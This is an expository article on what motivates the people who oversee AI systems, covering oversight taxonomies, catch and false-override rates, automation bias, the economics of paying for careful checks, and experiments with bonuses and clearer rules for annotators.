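# How incentives and intrinsic motivation affect the people who oversee AI systems

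## What overseers do and how their performance is measured

Overseers are people assigned to check what an AI system decides, recommends or produces, and to correct it where needed. Hospitals, courts and social media companies already rely on them, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require them for high-risk systems. The hope is that a person will catch the system's errors and judge unusual cases better than it can. But adding a person does not in itself produce better outcomes, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) pointed out in a briefing on automated decisions. The overseer may lack the authority to change anything or the knowledge to see that something is wrong, or may not be trying very hard.

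An overseer's diligence is the effort she puts into checking, as distinct from her ability to find errors. It may depend on both external incentives and intrinsic motivation. An external incentive is a consequence that other people attach to the work, such as pay, a target, a sanction or reappointment. Intrinsic motivation is her willingness to do the task because she finds it interesting or satisfying in itself. Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that the effect of both on overseers still needed research. A project at the same institute, *The Emerging Laws of Oversight*, set out in 2022 to test how actual overseers perform under existing law.

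### The loan officer and the auditor

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score applications for small-business loans. A loan officer sees that the system recommends refusing an application, reads the applicant's accounts and decides. She can accept the recommendation or override it, which means rejecting or changing the system's output. Six months later, an auditor reads the logs of thousands of recommendations and the officers' responses, and notices that the system gives lower scores to applicants with irregular income. He can ask the bank to reopen cases or retrain the system, but he cannot change a decision an applicant has already received.

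Laux distinguishes these jobs by whether the overseer has counterfactual influence, meaning that her involvement could have changed the initial decision. The loan officer has this influence, so her oversight is first-degree. The auditor can only correct a decision after it has been made, which is second-degree oversight, as are reviews and appeals. Meta has both kinds. Its content moderators decide whether certain posts stay up, and an Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the board restored a post that the company's partly automated system had removed. Developers are harder to classify. A developer who sets the fraud score above which a card payment fails influences every later refusal without seeing any of them, and Laux would decide case by case whether to count that person as an overseer.

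The newer *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts overseers into three layers. Real-time overseers halt or change single outputs, systemic overseers redesign or retrain the system, and compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts. The loan officer is a real-time overseer. The auditor could belong to either of the other layers, depending on what he does with his findings. Laux's simpler division is more useful for questions of motivation because it reflects people's positions in relation to the organization. The officer is an employee with a queue of files, while the auditor may be an outsider whom the bank itself chose.

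Laux names two problems that can arise in either job, lack of competence and wrong incentives. Combining these with the two degrees of oversight gives four areas of concern, which the bank's two overseers can illustrate.

| | First-degree: the loan officer | Second-degree: the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of competence | Does not know which kinds of applicant the system tends to misjudge | Lacks the statistics to find a bias spread over thousands of files |
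| Wrong incentives | Gains nothing by forming a view of her own | Softens his findings to win the next contract |

Each job needs different competence. In Laux's medical example, a doctor has to know medicine and how to work with a medical AI system, while someone auditing that system needs advanced statistical training but perhaps not a full medical education. His incentive category includes self-interest and the auditor's wish for repeat business, but also boredom and lack of time. Lack of time fits awkwardly there, because an officer with ninety seconds per file may be as motivated as anyone, and a bonus for accuracy would not give her more time.

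### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and sets out four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference. She lacks it if the stop button is broken or if her workplace ignores her interventions by default. Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation in which she is deciding. The loan officer needs to know what is in the file, where the system is weak and what an override would lead to. Self-control means that she can decide on any course open to her and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can take this ability away, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions mean that she wants to reduce the risk while giving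 other people's interests suitable weight.

Only one of the four conditions, fitting intentions, concerns what the overseer wants. But Sterz and colleagues also discuss sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, and they list motivation as helping with self-control and epistemic access as well as fitting intentions. It doesn't help with causal power, because a motivated overseer still can't intervene with a control that doesn't work.

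An overseer's epistemic access depends on motivation as well as on training and good information. A bank officer who has an applicant's accounts on her screen but never opens them lacks knowledge of the file because she did not make the effort. If the bank later finds that she did not know about the applicant's second source of income, it cannot tell from that alone whether she needs training. Laux's two challenges are conceptually separate, but it is rarely possible to tell from a single missed error which one caused it.

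Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are effective when they are morally responsible for the outcome and have fitting intentions. Having causal power, epistemic access and self-control is enough to make someone morally responsible. So a loan officer who knew a loan refusal was bad, could have stopped it and had self-control, but did not care, is fully responsible but still ineffective. Conflicting duties can also undermine an overseer's intentions. The paper describes a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfairness, and whose duties conflict when fairness seems to require inviting a weaker candidate. A loan officer who oversees the system and is also responsible for her branch's lending has a similar problem.

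### Catch rate and false override rate

Effectiveness in this sense comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of it a given job requires. Answering that question means measuring effectiveness. The share of files that end up right is a poor measure, though it is the obvious one.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 loan files, an AI system makes 20 errors. An overseer reads the files and overrides 30 of the system's outputs, 15 rightly and 15 wrongly. Her catch rate, the share of the system's errors that she finds and corrects, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Her false override rate, the share of the system's correct outputs that she wrongly changes, is 15 out of 980, or about 1.5%. She missed 5 errors and introduced 15, so 20 files are wrong at the end, the same number as if she had approved everything without reading it.

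| | Overseer who reads the files | Overseer who approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 30 | 0 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 0% |
| False override rate | 1.5% | 0% |
| Files wrong at the end | 20 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 98% |

Overall accuracy does not distinguish these two people. If *p* is the share of outputs that the system gets wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, then the share of outputs that are wrong after review is *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. This is lower than *p* only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. With an error rate of 2%, the catch rate must be more than 49 times the false override rate for the overseer to improve accuracy. The careful reader in the example has a catch rate exactly 49 times the false override rate, so the review leaves accuracy unchanged.

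The careful reader and her colleague each leave 20 files wrong, but not the same 20, and the two sets may do different amounts of harm. If letting one of the system's errors through does twice as much damage as spoiling a correct output, the careful reader leaves 25 units of damage and her colleague leaves 40. Counting overrides is no better a measure of performance than accuracy. Someone who overrode 30 files at random would have the same count as the careful reader, but would catch fewer than one error on average and leave about 49 files wrong.

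Researchers on human–AI decision-making describe the same quantities in terms of over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A low catch rate therefore indicates over-reliance, and a high false override rate indicates under-reliance. The same person can often make both errors. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI advice was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice on 9.7%, which gives a false override rate of about 28% and a catch rate of about 39%. They made the right choice on about 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by always following the advice.

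Accuracy can mislead, as two of that experiment's interface conditions show. Participants overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice in one condition, compared with 35.4% and 22.6% in the other. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, the second group was more accurate overall, at roughly 67% against 62%. A manager who chose between the interfaces on accuracy alone would pick the one where participants accepted more of the system's errors.

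Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, or how well people can detect errors, from response bias, their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. The standard index of sensitivity, *d′*, is *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An overseer who overrides at random scores zero. Participants in the two interface conditions scored about 0.3 and 0.4, so both groups could barely tell good advice from bad, and they differed mostly in their readiness to override. The careful reader of loan files scores about 2.8.

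Sensitivity depends on motivation as well as ability. An able officer who skims will miss the cues that separate good recommendations from bad ones, and her *d′* will fall just as a novice's would. Response bias does not necessarily measure motivation, since her readiness to override may reflect an honest view of which mistake is worse.

Both rates also require knowing which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work often nobody knows. The bank finds out which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases with known answers, which makes the work somewhat less realistic. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most writing on the subject as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies that use proxy measures and mostly artificial verification tasks. Most published figures of this kind therefore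 describe people in experiments, whose pay, workload and colleagues differ from those of a loan officer.

### What automation bias leaves unexplained

Automation bias is the usual explanation when overseers let errors through. It is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for information oneself. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes it as the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts an early demonstration from aviation, a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

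The term describes what the pilots did, but not why. Some people follow a system because checking is tedious, and a well-designed reward might make them more diligent. Others follow it because they wrongly believe it is more accurate than they are. Even very hard-working people can make this mistake, and paying them more to be careful may only make them follow the system more closely.

Jovchevski and colleagues divide cases of automation bias by what the person does with evidence against the system's output. They regard weak automation bias, in which the person never looks at this evidence, as a kind of negligence. They cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students wrote electronic prescriptions. On simple cases, incorrect computer advice raised the rate of wrong prescriptions by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could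 have exposed the error. In strong automation bias, the person considers the evidence but follows the system anyway. In their example, a loan officer judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy and knows that the system was trained on data with too few such people. He still defers to its high-risk label because it has usually been right.

This division roughly separates low effort from misjudgement, but a mistaken belief can also cause neglect that looks like laziness. An officer who is convinced that the system never errs, for example, has a reason to leave the accounts unopened. She may also leave them unopened because she has no time. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload from automation bias, along with cases where people follow a system they distrust because doing so is professionally safer.

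Researchers can narrow down why a person accepted wrong advice by recording what she thinks before the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this. If a participant starts with the right answer and then gets wrong advice, changing her answer counts as over-reliance on the AI system and keeping it counts as correct self-reliance. This separates people who had reached the right answer from those who never found it. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, also described by Jovchevski and colleagues, 28 pathology experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue. In 38 of them, about 7%, an expert gave up a correct assessment for a wrong AI recommendation. Those experts had already formed a judgement, so idleness is a poor explanation, though they may have doubted their first estimate.

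Another approach is to make the error so obvious that ability hardly matters. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with each of its five answers marked correct or incorrect, together with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposal was always wrong, because the exercise deserved an 8 for some teachers, making the proposal too harsh, and a 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or to an AI system. When the proposal was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if it was attributed to a colleague and 1.59 points if it was attributed to AI. The regression estimate of the attribution's effect was larger, at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, the attribution made no detectable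 difference.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to the ability and responsibility that teachers ascribed to the algorithm, which would make it a case of misjudgement. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the effect itself, because they randomised the label but teachers reported their beliefs afterwards. On average, teachers also rated the supposed algorithm less favourably than the supposed colleague. Teachers may have left harsh marks in place under the AI label because they trusted the machine's grading, or because they read the exercise less closely once they saw that a machine had graded it.

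## Why careful checking costs more to motivate as AI errors become rarer

A teacher who reads an exercise less closely because a machine has already graded it may be making a sensible choice. Close reading takes effort, and if the machine is nearly always right, most of that effort changes nothing. Economists therefore assume that people check carefully only when they gain enough from it to justify the effort. If so, an employer may have to pay more for diligence as its AI system improves, though how much more depends on what exactly it pays for.

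### Two ways to pay for a careful check

Suppose the bank's AI system gets a share *e* of its recommendations wrong. If the loan officer checks a file carefully, she has a chance *q* of finding any error in it. The check takes time and effort that she values at *c*. From here on, *c* means this value, not the catch rate, which is *q* for someone who checks every file carefully. A careless check takes no time or effort and finds nothing. The bank cannot see how carefully she reads and cannot fine her, so it can only reward results.

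It could offer a catch bonus, paying her *b* whenever she overrides the system and someone confirms that she was right. A careful check produces a confirmed catch with probability *eq*, so it earns her *eqb* on average. She will check if *eqb* ≥ *c*, so the bonus must be at least *c*/(*eq*).

Or it could offer a no-failure reward, paying her *w* for every file that isn't later found to have been decided wrongly. The decision is right with probability 1 − *e* if she doesn't check and 1 − *e* + *eq* if she does, because checking corrects a share *q* of the errors. Checking therefore raises her chance of getting the reward by *eq*, so *w* must again be at least *c*/(*eq*).

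Both schemes need payments of the same size, but the bank pays the no-failure reward far more often than the catch bonus. It pays the catch bonus on a share *eq* of files, so the smallest bonus that works costs *c* per file on average, whatever the error rate. It pays the no-failure reward on almost every file, including those where checking made no difference, so the average cost per file is *c*(1 − *e* + *eq*)/(*eq*), which grows roughly in proportion to 1/*e* as errors become rarer.

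The table gives illustrative figures for a check that costs the officer £0.10 and finds 80% of errors.

| AI error rate | Smallest bonus or reward that works | Average cost per file of the catch bonus | Average cost per file of the no-failure reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £2.50 | £0.10 | £2.48 |
| 1% | £12.50 | £0.10 | £12.48 |
| 0.1% | £125 | £0.10 | £124.98 |

Ten pence pays for about 30 seconds of work at £12 an hour. Checking a real loan file would take longer, and every amount in the table would rise in proportion.

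An officer gets nearly all of the no-failure reward whether or not she checks. At an error rate of 0.1%, an officer who approves everything unread still collects an average of £124.88 per file. One who checks carefully collects £124.98 but spends 10p worth of effort, which leaves her with the same £124.88. To offer the extra 10p for checking, the bank has to pay £124.88 that she would get anyway. Economists call such a surplus a rent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same effect in investment projects, where better AI raises the worker's rent because it makes a project more likely to succeed even when she shirks.

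The result depends heavily on the bank being unable to see her reading or fine her for errors. If it could see her reading, it would pay 10p for each careful check. If it could fine her £125 for every error she let through, she would check to avoid the fines, and 12.5p a file would cover both her effort and the fines for errors that even a careful check misses. But one missed error would then cost her the pay for a thousand files, so few people would take the job.

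### The human–AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). As Yin, Su and Li (2026) summarise the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, a rational worker can free-ride on an AI system that rarely errs, and preventing this takes payments that scale inversely with the system's error rate. Yin and colleagues treat the result as a special case of their own theorem, which assumes that the employer cannot observe effort or make negative payments, that the worker is indifferent to risk, and that pay rises by a fixed amount with each correct output. Bastani and Cachon's result therefore resembles the no-failure reward. The result does not apply to the catch bonus, which depends on whether the system was originally wrong, because a count of correct final decisions does not show that.

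Employers have a reason to use the no-failure reward even though it is expensive. A bank learns about defaults and complaints in its normal business, but to confirm that a checker caught an error, it has to establish that the system would have been wrong. The no-failure reward still depends on failures coming to light, and if only half of them do, the reward has to double.

Knowledge at Wharton's partly AI-generated summary of the research lists three ways a rational employer might respond. It might limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The last response follows from the arithmetic of the no-failure reward, even though it sounds perverse. If each uncorrected wrong decision costs the bank £20,000, again an illustrative figure, its costs per file are as follows.

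| AI error rate | Reward payments | Errors missed despite checking | Total with checking | Total with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £2.48 | £200 | £202.48 | £1,000 |
| 0.5% | £24.98 | £20 | £44.98 | £100 |
| 0.3% | £41.64 | £12 | £53.64 | £60 |
| 0.1% | £124.98 | £4 | £128.98 | £20 |

A bank choosing between systems with error rates of 0.5% and 0.3% would be better off with the 0.5% system, because the extra reward payments needed with the more accurate one outweigh the benefit of fewer errors. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* formally models a similar tension, in which pairing people with a higher-performing algorithm can produce worse results than pairing them with a lower-performing one.

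At a 0.1% error rate, the bank does best to stop paying for checks, even though both sides could gain from them. A careful check costs the officer 10p of effort and saves the bank £16 on average. A catch bonus would cost the bank that 10p and cut its total cost per file from £20 to £4.10. The paradox concerns the checks an employer gives up as AI improves. It is not a general argument against improving AI, because even unchecked, this system costs the bank less than any other in the table.

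More elaborate schemes can reduce the problem. Random spot checks don't lower the total reward bill, because a bank that examines one file in ten pays a tenth as often but has to offer ten times as much. Judging files in batches does lower it. Suppose the bank pays a single bonus for 1,000 files, and only if none of them turns out to be wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, an officer who checks every file has an 82% chance of an error-free batch, compared with 37% for one who checks none. If she values the effort of checking the batch at £100, a bonus of about £222 is enough to motivate her, and the bank pays about 18p per file on average instead of £125.

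Yin and colleagues argue that any scheme based only on the accuracy of the worker's output eventually runs into the same problem. For a worker indifferent to risk, their lower bound on the payment rises with the logarithm of 1/*e*, which is much slower than 1/*e* but still has no limit. The batch of 1,000 becomes expensive again as errors get rarer, reaching £12.55 per file at an error rate of 0.001%. The bank could lengthen the batch to bring the cost back down. But even with 1,000 files and an error rate of 0.1%, a careful officer loses the whole bonus almost one time in five because of errors she could not find. And if she hears of one failure halfway through, the bonus gives her no reason to check the rest.

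### Confirming catches and paying for them

The catch bonus looks like the obvious solution, at a steady 10p per file. It has weaknesses that the simple model hides.

On a yes-or-no decision, an officer can "catch" every error the system makes by reversing every recommendation without opening a file. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that an officer who doesn't read the file finds nothing. With a bonus of £125 and an error rate of 0.1%, blind reversal earns her 12.5p per file for no effort, while honest checking earns her 10p and costs her 10p. Blind reversal would also make 999 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. The bank could require her to point to the evidence for each override, or add a small fixed payment per file that she forfeits when she overrides wrongly. In this example, 13p would be enough to make blind reversal unattractive. Either way, the bank has to track her false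 override rate as well as her catches.

Somebody must also decide which overrides were right, and later events often don't show this. When the officer overturns an approval, the bank cannot learn whether the applicant would have repaid, so it needs a second reader. The second reader will find plenty of mistakes, because he sees only overrides, but he may have many overrides to check. An officer who catches 80% of errors and has the 1.5% false override rate of the careful reader described earlier would make about 158 overrides in 10,000 files, of which only 8 would be right. If the second reader costs £10 per override, checking them all costs 16p per file, which is more than the bonuses.

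Yin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by paying bonuses on seeded errors, to which the employer already knows the answers.

Rare bonuses also make an officer's pay less predictable. An officer who reads 50 files a day at an error rate of 5% collects two bonuses of £2.50 on an average day. At 0.1%, she collects an average of one £125 bonus every 25 working days, and has a 37% chance of finding no errors in that time even if she checks carefully. Her bonuses average £5 a day in both cases. But if she dislikes uncertainty, the bank must offer more than £125, which raises its average cost above 10p a file.

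How much more the bank must pay depends on how strongly the officer dislikes uncertain pay. Suppose her satisfaction from each payment rises with its square root, and £2.50 is just enough to make her check when the error rate is 5%. At 0.1%, the bonus would have to be £6,250, and the bank would pay £5 per file on average. This assumption is extreme for somebody with a salary to live on, who probably values £125 fifty times as much as £2.50. Someone who enjoys long odds might even work for less. The claim that the catch bonus costs the same at every error rate is therefore exact only for an officer who cares only about her average earnings.

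### AI that is weak in predictable places

An employer can also reduce the effort that careful checking takes by changing where the errors fall. In the examples so far, every file is equally likely to contain an error, so the officer has to search them all. Knowledge at Wharton reports that organisations benefit when AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the cases where it is likely to fail.

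The saving can be very large. Suppose a system has an overall error rate of 0.1%, but all its errors fall among applicants with irregular income, who make up 2% of the files and so have an error rate of 5%. The bank can offer the £2.50 no-failure reward on those files and let the rest through unchecked. This costs about 5p per file when averaged over all the files, compared with about £125 when the same number of errors could be anywhere. The officer catches as many errors as before while reading a fiftieth of the files.

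This is a good argument for predictability, and it does not require making the system worse overall, but the officer or the bank needs to know where it is weak. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes judging when to let AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing its output or fixing it.

The AI system's confidence can help determine which cases people should check. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy in its analysis was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's predictions. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

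When cases are sorted this way, nobody looks for the system's confident errors. If the bank's system starts to misjudge applicants with ordinary salaries, perhaps after an update, the officer will not notice because she no longer reads their files. The bank would need another way to discover that the system's weaknesses had changed, such as having someone read a random sample of the remaining 98%. That person would find almost no errors, so the bank would again have to motivate someone to check carefully, though for fewer files.

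### People who care about the decision

The officer in these examples wants only money and rest, but real overseers often care what happens to the applicant or the patient. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a person who has her own stake in the decision and receives no bonus. She and an AI system both try to discover which of several projects is best. The AI succeeds with probability *A* at no extra cost, while her chance of success depends on her effort. She gains *b* if her favourite project goes ahead. If the AI's choice goes ahead, she gains only β*b*, where β is a number up to 1 that measures how far she shares her employer's preferences.

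If she has the final say, discovering the best project is worth *b*(1 − β*A*) to her on average, because without it she would often have ended up with the AI's choice, which she partly likes. If the AI has the final say, the discovery is worth only *b*(1 − *A*) on average, because it matters only when the AI has found nothing. Both values fall as the AI improves. Suppose that *b* is 1, β is 0.5 and effort reduces her payoff by half the square of her chance of success. When *A* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, her chance of success falls from 70% to 55% if she decides, and from 40% to 10% if the AI does.

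Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sensibly leave a person in charge even when the AI would choose better, because authority gives her a reason to find things out. They also find that the employer may prefer a weaker AI. Suppose the AI has the final say and the person's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the employer as the employer's own favourite. With the same cost of effort, the employer gets 80% of the best possible result with no AI, but only 69% with an AI that succeeds three times in eight, because the person tries less hard. The employer gains from having the AI only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

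A good AI system makes a person's effort less likely to matter, which weakens her reason to try even if she cares about the result. Unlike Bastani and Cachon's paradox, this effect does not depend on pay. It also appears in the checking model. If the loan officer would give £50 of her own money to prevent a wrong decision, a careful check is worth 0.8 × *e* × £50 to her, where *e* is the error rate, and she will check without a bonus until that rate falls below 0.25%. A doctor who would give £10,000 to avoid missing a tumour, and whose checks cost the same 10p, would keep checking until the rate fell below one in 80,000. Whether professional norms alone can sustain attention when AI rarely fails therefore depends on how strongly the professional cares and how long each check takes, so Knowledge at Wharton's advice that they cannot is too sweeping.

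Professionals also don't always rely on a good system. In a study of several hundred radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators, also covered in Wharton's discussion, the AI tool alone did better than about three quarters of the radiologists. On average, they performed about as well with the tool as without it. They responded to its predictions but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement, whereas free-riding would have led them to give the predictions too much. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. A person can therefore make less effort and still trust her own hasty view over the machine's.

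A personal stake can motivate someone to work hard for the wrong reason. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives Athey's example of hiring managers who prefer people who look like them. An unbiased AI system might prompt such a manager to read every application so he can argue for his favourites. He would be diligent, but would lack the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. If the company lets the AI overrule him, he has less reason to read the applications.

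All of these people decide how much effort to make based on what they believe the error rate is, and they may be wrong. Suppose the bank's system is wrong in 1% of cases and the bank offers a catch bonus of £12.50, just enough to make checking worthwhile. An officer who thinks the error rate is 0.1% expects a careful check to earn her 1p, when it would earn 10p, so she leaves the file unread. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model this problem with a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a better system always raises total output, because she rightly spends less effort on each project and completes more of them. If she overestimates the AI, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range a better system lowers total output.

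When an officer overestimates the system, giving her accurate information about its errors may cost the firm less than a larger bonus. But correcting an officer who underestimates the system can reduce the firm's profit, since Qi and Wang show that her excess effort sometimes benefits the firm.

The officer's concern for the applicant matters only when there is an error to find, so its effect shrinks with the error rate. If she is also intrinsically motivated, meaning that she finds the checking itself satisfying, she gets that satisfaction from every file, including the 999 in 1,000 that contain no error. If the satisfaction were worth 6p per file, the bonus would have to cover only the remaining 4p of her effort, and at an error rate of 0.1% it could fall from £125 to £50. At 10p or more, she would need no bonus at any error rate. This assumes that offering the bonus does not spoil her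 enjoyment, and that long runs of correct files neither bore her nor make her worse at noticing errors.

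## Paying overseers for accuracy

The loan officer's bonus can only work if money makes her check more carefully and careful checking finds more errors. Researchers can test both by offering a bonus to some people and not to others. In one of the clearest such experiments, participants labelled images rather than checking an AI system. Developers need this work to train AI systems.

### Clear rules and a £3 bonus

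Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people from the online platform Prolific to judge from 100 photographs whether building entrances were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. They randomly gave each annotator one of three sets of instructions. The vaguest was a standard, which said only that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help. The full rules prohibited steps, allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm, and required a handrail on any ramp. The incomplete rules also covered steps and ramps but left out the 2 cm limit and the handrail.

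About half of the annotators received only the base pay of £4.50. The others could earn another £3 for accuracy. After the task, the researchers drew ten answers at random from each annotator eligible for the bonus and paid it if at least eight were correct. These annotators could not know in advance which answers would count, so they had a reason to take care over all of them.

| Group | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
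|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | About the same as full rules |
| Full rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus, all instructions | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus, all instructions | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| Full rules and bonus | 86.7% | 3.4 |

Full rules raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points over the vague standard, a relative improvement of 14%. The bonus raised it by 1.9 points, which Laux and colleagues call a 3% improvement, although these averages imply about 2.4%. The group with both full rules and the bonus was the most accurate and the slowest. That group's accuracy is 87.5% in the paper's abstract but 86.7% in the results section, rounded to 87% in the accompanying chart.

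The bonus made a statistically significant difference only among annotators who had the full rules. Extra care may have helped only them because they knew what to look for. The time annotators spent on the task supports this explanation, since working more slowly went with higher accuracy only among those with the full rules.

### Why the rules were cheaper

Full rules added about 11 correct labels per 100 images and took an extra 38 seconds, while the bonus added about two and took an extra 67 seconds. If all the images were equally difficult, someone with 80.1% accuracy would have a 68% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, so the bonus would cost about £2 per person on average, or roughly £1 for each additional correct label.

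Most of that money pays for accuracy people would have achieved anyway. An annotator who ignored the bonus and stayed at 78.2% accuracy would still have a 62% chance of receiving it. This is the same kind of rent the bank pays under a no-failure reward. It arises because the bonus depends on the total number of correct answers, including the easy ones.

Laux and colleagues did not measure the cost of writing the rules, so the comparison leaves it out. An employer pays that cost only once, so it matters less as the number of images grows. A smaller bonus might also have worked nearly as well, since the experiment tested only one amount, two thirds of the base pay. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that rules were cheaper for this task and this bonus, but not a general estimate of what accuracy costs.

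### How labelling differs from checking an AI system

Like oversight, labelling can involve long runs of similar yes-or-no judgements, in which a person can miss a problem or see one that isn't there. In this comparison, a barrier at the entrance is the error to be found. Annotators with the vague standard caught 60% of the barriers, and those with full rules caught 76%. They were much better at recognising entrances without a barrier, with accuracy between 86% and 95% depending on the group. Even with full rules, annotators missed nearly a quarter of the barriers, although half the photographs contained one.

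An overseer usually errs much less often than the annotators did, and she can avoid work more easily. The annotators had no suggested answer, so they had to look at each photograph or guess. The loan officer can accept the AI system's recommendation without opening the file and will nearly always be right.

This makes the £3 bonus a poor model for paying overseers. Suppose the bank drew ten of the officer's decisions at random and paid her if at least eight were correct. If the AI system were right 98% of the time, she could approve all its output unread and collect the bonus 99.9% of the time. Even if the bank required all ten decisions to be correct, she would still collect it 82% of the time.

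The large effect of the rules also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers used the same rules to decide which labels were correct. An annotator who had only the vague standard might reasonably accept a ramp without a handrail, and the researchers would mark her wrong. Some of the improvement therefore came from telling people the researchers' definition of a barrier rather than from helping them see barriers they had overlooked. Laux and colleagues reply that even people with the full rules made mistakes, that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable, and that they based the rules on German building codes.

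Their reply is reasonable for building entrances, and it suggests when the result would apply to oversight. If a bank can describe in advance what a wrong recommendation looks like, giving its officers that description may improve their checking for less money than a bonus would. The description is less likely to help with unusual cases, which are part of the reason for having an overseer.

### Paying people to answer for themselves

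In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Satzger and colleagues (2025) gave participants an AI system's answers to find out whether people accept wrong ones partly because ordinary payment schemes make it sensible to do so.

Suppose a participant earns 6p for every correct answer, and working one out for herself takes effort that she values at 1p. The effort is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than one sixth, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 70% of the time will therefore accept answers from an AI system that is right only 55% of the time. She may know perfectly well that she is better than the system, but the improvement isn't worth the effort to her. In general, she accepts the AI's answer when

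*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*),

where *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> are the AI's and her own chances of being right, *λ* is the cost of her effort, *γ* is the reward for a correct answer and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. Larger rewards and penalties shrink the last term but never remove it completely. A bonus of *λ*/*P*<sub>H</sub> for each correct answer she works out herself does remove it, because on average the bonus repays her effort. In this example it would be about 1.4p.

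To test the idea, the researchers recruited 180 people on Prolific and divided them into three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI system's answer and confidence rating, then either accepted the answer or gave their own. The researchers selected the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them.

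People in the baseline group earned 6p for each correct answer, however they reached it. Those in the flat-bonus group earned 3p for a correct answer and another 3p if they had chosen to answer for themselves. Those in the targeted-bonus group also earned 3p for a correct answer, but their bonus was 6p and applied only to the 15 photographs where the AI's confidence was low. Each scheme paid at most £1.80, on top of a fixed £1.

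| | Baseline | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer, then gave the same answer as the AI | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer. But the measure only records which button they pressed, and participants who chose to answer for themselves had already seen the AI's answer, so they could repeat it and still collect the bonus. Some matching answers must have been honest, since a person and the AI will give the same answer when both recognise the object. Other participants said they had agreed with the AI and chosen to answer for themselves only because it paid more.

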